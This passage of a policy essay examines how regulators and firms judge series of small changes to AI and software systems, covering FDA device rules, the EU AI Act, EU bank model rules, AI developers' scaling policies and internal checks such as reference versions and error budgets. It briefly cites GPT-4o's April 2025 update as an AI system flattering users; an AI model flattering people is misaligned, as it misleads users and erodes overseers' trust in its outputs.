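None of the approaches treats the analyst as the main culprit. That seems right, so the small size of his update is a good excuse for him but not for the bank. The verdict would change if he had heard about the new pass mark, realised what it would do to people with gaps in their employment, and said nothing, because he could easily have helped them.

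The approaches differ most if the bank was careful. Suppose it had tested every pair of settings, and the nurse lost her loan because of three settings that did harm only in combination. No individual was negligent, and the bank as a whole had used a reasonable procedure. Nobody would be to blame under either individual shares or corporate agency. The nurse would still get compensation under strict liability. Under Young's model, lenders should still stop treating years of caring for a parent as a defect in an application, even though nobody had broken a rule.

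The bank could combine several of these approaches by compensating the nurse without waiting to establish fault, giving one manager authority over both the standard value and the pass mark, and blaming only people who ignored what they knew. She may still want somebody to say that the refusal was wrong, and a bank can pay her under strict liability without admitting anything.

The variation with the vendor is harder because nobody is in charge of both firms. They could appoint someone jointly, or agree in their contract on who pays when a change causes unjustified refusals. But the nurse is not a party to that contract, and a vendor with many customers has little reason to accept such a term from one bank.

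## Do any rules judge small changes together?

A regulator can impose duties that a vendor has little reason to accept in a contract. Rules for medical devices, high-risk AI systems and banks' risk models already require firms to report or reassess some changes. Whether such rules detect a series of small changes that are harmful together depends on what counts as one change, which version the firm compares it with, and who has to assess their combined effect.

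### Software changes in US medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Under FDA regulation, the manufacturer of a cleared device must submit a new 510(k) before making a major change to its intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". FDA's non-binding guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), explains how to apply this regulation to software.

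The manufacturer first judges whether a change needs a submission to the FDA. If it intends the change to affect safety or effectiveness significantly, it probably has to submit, even when the change is an improvement. Otherwise it assesses the risks, including side effects such as an operating system upgrade disrupting other code in the device. If it decides not to submit, routine testing must confirm that decision, and the manufacturer has to reconsider if a result is unexpected. The FDA treats bug fixes, patches and "tweaks" all as design changes, but most changes made only for security don't need a submission.

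Two of the principles deal with combined changes. A manufacturer that makes several changes at once should assess them both separately and in aggregate. Each time it changes the device, it should compare the result with the device in its most recently cleared 510(k), not with the latest version it sold. When the cumulative effect crosses the threshold, it should submit a new 510(k) that also describes any smaller changes since the last clearance that are of a kind the first submission would have covered.

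The guidance gives no number for a significant loss, but suppose the X-ray company applies its own limit of one percentage point to its twelve half-point losses. The third update brings the loss to 1.5 points, so the company has to submit. If the FDA clears that version, it becomes the new reference, and the sixth, ninth and twelfth updates each trigger another submission. The FDA would examine the decline four times in a year instead of never. But it would see four losses of 1.5 points rather than the full six-point decline, because each version is compared only with the last one cleared.

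The rule also relies on the manufacturer to notice the combined loss. A company whose tests are too small to detect each loss may sincerely believe it has nothing to add up. The FDA may not learn of the loss from hospitals either. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after it goes on sale, the agency's database of adverse events can't capture gradual deterioration because that isn't a reportable event.

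### Approving a range of changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve changes in advance, as the agency had proposed for AI software in 2019. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission each time. The agency issued its final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024, and the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

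A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance they should achieve. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The X-ray company might plan to retrain its software on images from new scanners, test every version on images not used in training, and release only versions that detect at least 88% of fractures. The FDA would then judge the company's policy for updates, much as Quinn wanted the self-torturer to choose a stopping point before he touched the dial.

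FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) reports that the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications in each plan for changes approved in advance. Acceptable modifications include new types of input, retraining, a different model architecture and slight adaptations of the intended use, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024).

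The advice on which baseline to use is stricter than in the 2017 guidance. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, and testing the whole device both after each change and for all the planned changes together. *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a law-firm commentary on the 2025 edition published by Mondaq, also describes an impact assessment that covers changes individually and cumulatively.

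Using two reference versions closes most, but not all, of the gap that Feng and colleagues found in their simulations. Suppose the X-ray software improves from 90% to 94% and then loses half a point in each of eight updates. With a margin of one point, every version passes against its predecessor, and none is worse than the original, yet the software ends up four points below its peak. Testing against every approved version, or at least the best one so far, would catch this.

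Congress also set a rule for manufacturers that want to show a new device is equivalent to one with a plan. They must compare it with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Accumulated changes under one plan therefore can't become the standard for the next device unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a separate submission.

If a version fails the plan's tests for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can ask a court for a seizure or an injunction.

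### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues showing that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), in a sample that covered only 2024.

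Of the 43 plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol for making them, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. The impact assessment is where a manufacturer would explain how its changes might interact, and more than a quarter of the plans had none reported. Some of these assessments may exist but be missing from the records, since manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of public summaries.

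Dabek and colleagues call the low use a "missed opportunity" and say the barriers are still unidentified. One likely reason for the low use is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to add such plans to EU device law, notes that developers of innovative AI often can't foresee what they will change. The bank's staff could have planned for a higher pass mark, but not for its effect on applicants with a standard value in their files.

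Even when an update follows a plan, the baseline can still move in part of a test. One example is an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same fixed targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. But for subgroups of patients, the plan compared it with the previous version to confirm that it was not unacceptably worse. If later updates follow the same method, accuracy for a small subgroup could decline from one update to the next (bio-creep) while the overall figures stay on target.

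Regulators elsewhere are adopting the idea. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for such plans in August 2026. The FDA is still working out how these plans should apply to generative AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper that suggests retesting modified devices against benchmarks, but doesn't specify what evidence a manufacturer needs if it chose an update because another AI model rated it highly. GPT-4o's April 2025 update shows the risk of relying on such ratings, since OpenAI trained and tested it on similar signals of approval.

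### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. The provider (usually the developer), sometimes with an outside body, checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Software that judges people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk, so the Act would cover the nurse's bank if it operated in the EU.

The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not planned in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined and documented in advance don't count. This is similar to an American change control plan, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be. A provider could try to describe its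 future changes so broadly that no change would ever need a new assessment.

The Act has no equivalent of the FDA's principle on cumulative effects. Its definition refers to "a change" and does not require the provider to group small ones. The Act can still cover a series of small changes, because the test is whether the system complies with the requirements, not whether it is worse than last month's version. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the X-ray company had declared an accuracy of at least 88%, the fifth update would put the software out of compliance by taking it to 87.5%, even though that update lowered accuracy by only half a point. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, so they can't stop measuring.

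This works only for qualities that somebody has made a requirement. The nurse's bank could keep its declared accuracy while refusing more carers, because they are a small share of applicants. The pass mark also may not be part of the AI system. The bank might call it a business decision about how to use the system's output, in which case raising it would not modify the system.

These duties are not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. For most systems on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply only after a significant change in design. Some older systems may therefore never come under it unless small changes are judged together.

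Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply in August 2025. A firm that modifies somebody else's model may itself become a provider, with duties limited to its modification. As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the firm as a provider if its modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

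The test is easy to apply but poorly suited to gradual change. If a firm retrains a model five times, using a tenth of the original computing power each time, it has used half in total, and the result depends on whether the five runs count as one modification. More importantly, the computing power used for a change is a weak guide to how much it affects behaviour. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code required no training but lowered the quality of its programming.

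### Many hands in the Act's treatment of AI agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach to change fits agents particularly badly. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended use and a general-purpose model mainly by its capabilities, estimated from training compute. But an agent's risks also depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings its users give it. A company might let an agent read its customers' emails in March, send replies in May and issue refunds in July. The model is the same throughout, and the stated purpose may still be customer service, so the risk can grow without triggering stricter duties.

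They describe the result as a problem of many hands. The Act gives separate duties to firms that develop models, build systems and use them, but it assumes that firms further down the chain can manage risks using what their suppliers disclose. A firm can do little to fulfil its duty if it learns about a model's weaknesses from a months-old document and cannot monitor or override the agent.

An agent's tools, such as a payment service or a web browser, often come from firms that provide neither the model nor the system and so fall outside the Act's main categories. For these firms, the Act relies mostly on contracts, and the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will get information to the people who need it. They suggest that the AI Office, or another central body, should pool the information firms already have to report, which would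 at least let someone see different firms' changes together.

That body would need enough staff to check. The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees across all its work in late 2025, and it pays senior technical staff much less than comparable public bodies do. The legal and institutional analysis by Gardhouse and colleagues is mostly a prediction of how the Act will perform, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

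### Splitting changes to bank models

European bank regulators have dealt more directly with firms that divide a large change into small ones. A bank must hold capital to absorb losses, and with its supervisor's permission it may calculate the amount using its own models of how likely borrowers are to default. A model that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital, so banks have a motive to adjust their models in that direction.

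The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 529/2014 requires a bank to get permission for any material change to such a model. A change is material if it lowers risk-weighted exposure (the value of the bank's loans, adjusted for risk) by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole banking group. The bank must tell its supervisor in advance about a change that lowers the figure for the model's loans by at least 5%, and can report most smaller changes afterwards. Some types of change, such as a new definition of default, can be material whatever their size.

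The regulation also forbids a bank to split one material change into several less material ones, and requires it to choose the stricter category when in doubt. This should stop a manager who has planned a 20% reduction from introducing it in four parts. It is less clear whether it stops an unplanned series of changes. Suppose six teams each make a sensible adjustment that lowers risk-weighted exposure by 4%. Each adjustment is below the 5% threshold, but together they lower exposure by about 22%. The bank hasn't split a material change, because the adjustments were never planned as one. Each percentage also compares the model just before one change with the model just after it, so none of them shows the total.

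The supervisor is better placed than the FDA to notice the combined effect of small changes, because the bank has to report even those, and someone who reads the whole year's list could add them up. But the rule protects depositors and the financial system, not applicants, and its percentage thresholds apply only to reductions in risk-weighted exposure. A change that made the bank refuse more people like the nurse would probably not come near those thresholds.

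### When AI developers reassess their models

Large AI developers also have their own policies on when to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The earliest versions set fixed intervals between tests. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months, to allow for progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during training.

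The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explicitly counted changes together. It required a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since that model. This is like comparing a device with the last cleared version. Two successive increases of 2.5 times would each fall below the compute threshold, but together they multiply to 6.25 times and exceed it.

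OpenAI moved away from fixed steps in its April 2025 framework, which covers new frontier models, agents that substantially extend what such models can do, and important changes in how the company deploys a model. It covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Someone therefore has to notice a jump, and a series of modest, expected gains may never include one. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports. Small changes can't avoid these reports by staying under a threshold, but how well the reports detect drift will depend on whether each one considers changes from before the previous report.

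Dropping the old triggers makes sense because computing power has become a worse measure of capability as developers find other ways to improve models, and full assessments take weeks of skilled work. But these policies cover catastrophic risks, so none of them would have caught GPT-4o's flattery. For ordinary behaviour, users depend on the separate launch checks that OpenAI and Anthropic promised after their incidents.

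Laws can also avoid the question of what counts as a change by regulating the developer instead of the model. Gardhouse and colleagues point to recent laws in California and New York that place their main duties on large AI developers. A large developer can't avoid those duties by keeping each update small, but a small company with a very capable agent may not be subject to them.

| Rules | What counts as one change | Compared with | Who adds up |
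|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on software changes | Any design change, alone and together with simultaneous ones | The last cleared device | The manufacturer |
| US change control plan | Each planned modification, and all of them in aggregate | The original and the last modified version | The manufacturer, by a method the FDA has approved |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A change the provider did not plan in the original assessment | The Act's requirements and the intended purpose | Nobody explicitly |
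| EU rules on bank models | A change that the bank has not split | The model just before the change | Nobody explicitly, but the supervisor sees every change |
| Anthropic's policy of October 2024 | All gains since the last full assessment | The last fully assessed model | Anthropic |

All of these rules are hard to apply when separate firms make the changes. The FDA's may come closest to covering that case, because the agency expects a manufacturer to know which versions of other companies' software its device contains. That makes it hard for the manufacturer to deny responsibility for a supplier's update.

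### Keeping a fixed reference version

A firm can judge small changes together without waiting for a regulator. The cheapest way is to keep an old version in working order and compare every new one with it. The evidence that this prevents slow decline comes mainly from simulations by Feng and colleagues, which also support keeping the best version so far. The firm also has to update its test cases, since an old version may look worse only because scanners or patients have changed.

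If a system makes decisions, the firm can run the reference version on live cases without acting on its answers. The bank could score every application a second time with the settings it used before either change, then list the people refused under the new settings who would have got a loan under the old ones. An applicant without an employment gap would be on the list if her score before any deduction was between 600 and 619, and one with a gap would be on it if her score was between 600 and 634. If scores are spread evenly over that range, people with gaps are 75% more likely to be on the list than people without them, and someone reading it might well ask why. The bank would still not know which of these people would have repaid, because it never lent to them.

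### Leaving some users on the old version

When a product changes how people behave, running two versions on the same case doesn't work, but a firm can keep a small group of users on the old version for months in a very long A/B test. This shows the total effect of everything released since, including interactions between changes that nobody thought to test. The group can be quite small because the total effect is much easier to detect than the effect of a single change.

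Some evidence suggests that long comparisons find effects that short ones miss. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments at Google in which people who saw too many advertisements, or poor ones, gradually learned to ignore them. A test lasting a week or two would mostly have recorded the extra clicks. Google used the results to halve the number of advertisements on mobile searches. The study covered one kind of change, not a long series of changes, but it shows that an effect can build up in users even when the product stays the same.

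A firm that keeps some users on an old version has to maintain two versions and fix security faults in both, and those users miss real improvements. That may be tolerable for a search page, but it would be hard to defend for hospital software if the new version finds more fractures. A long comparison also needs the right measure, since comparison with a group left on an older GPT-4o might only have shown that people liked the flattering version.

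### Setting a limit on total change

Comparison with a reference version shows how far a firm has moved but not when it should stop, so the firm can also set a limit on the total change. If the X-ray company allowed a drop of two points below its best version, four half-point losses would reach the limit, and the fifth update would have to wait until another one regained some accuracy. Confirming a two-point loss takes about 3,800 images per version if each version reads a different set, so the company could check for one a few times a year.

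Some software teams already set a shared limit on downtime, called an error budget. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. But downtime is much easier to measure than fairness or candour. Teams that share a budget may also claim their part of it early, and may come to treat a limit of two points as permission to lose two points.

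*Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes something similar for regulators of medical AI. They would require continuing proof that several running measures stay within set bounds, instead of approving a system once. One of these measures is cumulative regret, the total by which a system's decisions have turned out worse than the best available ones. Releasing a new version can't reset this total. But calculating it requires knowing how the alternative would have turned out, which a hospital or a bank often doesn't know.

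Repeated checks also need a limit on the total risk of a wrong approval, like the one Feng and colleagues used. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the analyst doing the testing is an AI system that keeps changing. Its theory is meant to control how often the analyst wrongly endorses an action, such as launching a feature, and allows the analyst to pass a case to a human expert instead of deciding.

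### Giving one person the total

All of these tools need somebody to look at the results and act on them. The best evidence for a single owner is Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, in which making one AI coder responsible, with power over every module, helped far more than making all eight responsible. Nobody has shown that this result applies to people, and Boeing's chief engineer didn't know how MCAS had changed despite having authority over the whole aircraft.

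The owner therefore needs information and authority as well as a title. At the bank, she would need a list of every change to the data, the model and the pass mark, a comparison with the old settings, and the power to reverse a change that another department wanted. That power would cause delays and quarrels, and she would sometimes block a harmless change, but without it she would be blamed for changes she could not reverse.

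Percy and d'Avila Garcez think it is no longer adequate to centre accountability on one product team, because the companies that own the underlying models revise them without publishing a schedule and have only a weak understanding of what each revision can do. This is a good objection to relying on that team alone, but the firm that sells the finished product can still measure its output. The firm whose assistant prepares patients for operations could ask it the same 500 questions every night and count how many answers leave out the instruction not to eat. If the supplier's update in May caused the assistant to drop that instruction from 2% of answers, the firm would see about ten omissions the next morning. It would then know that something had changed, and could warn the hospitals while it found out what.
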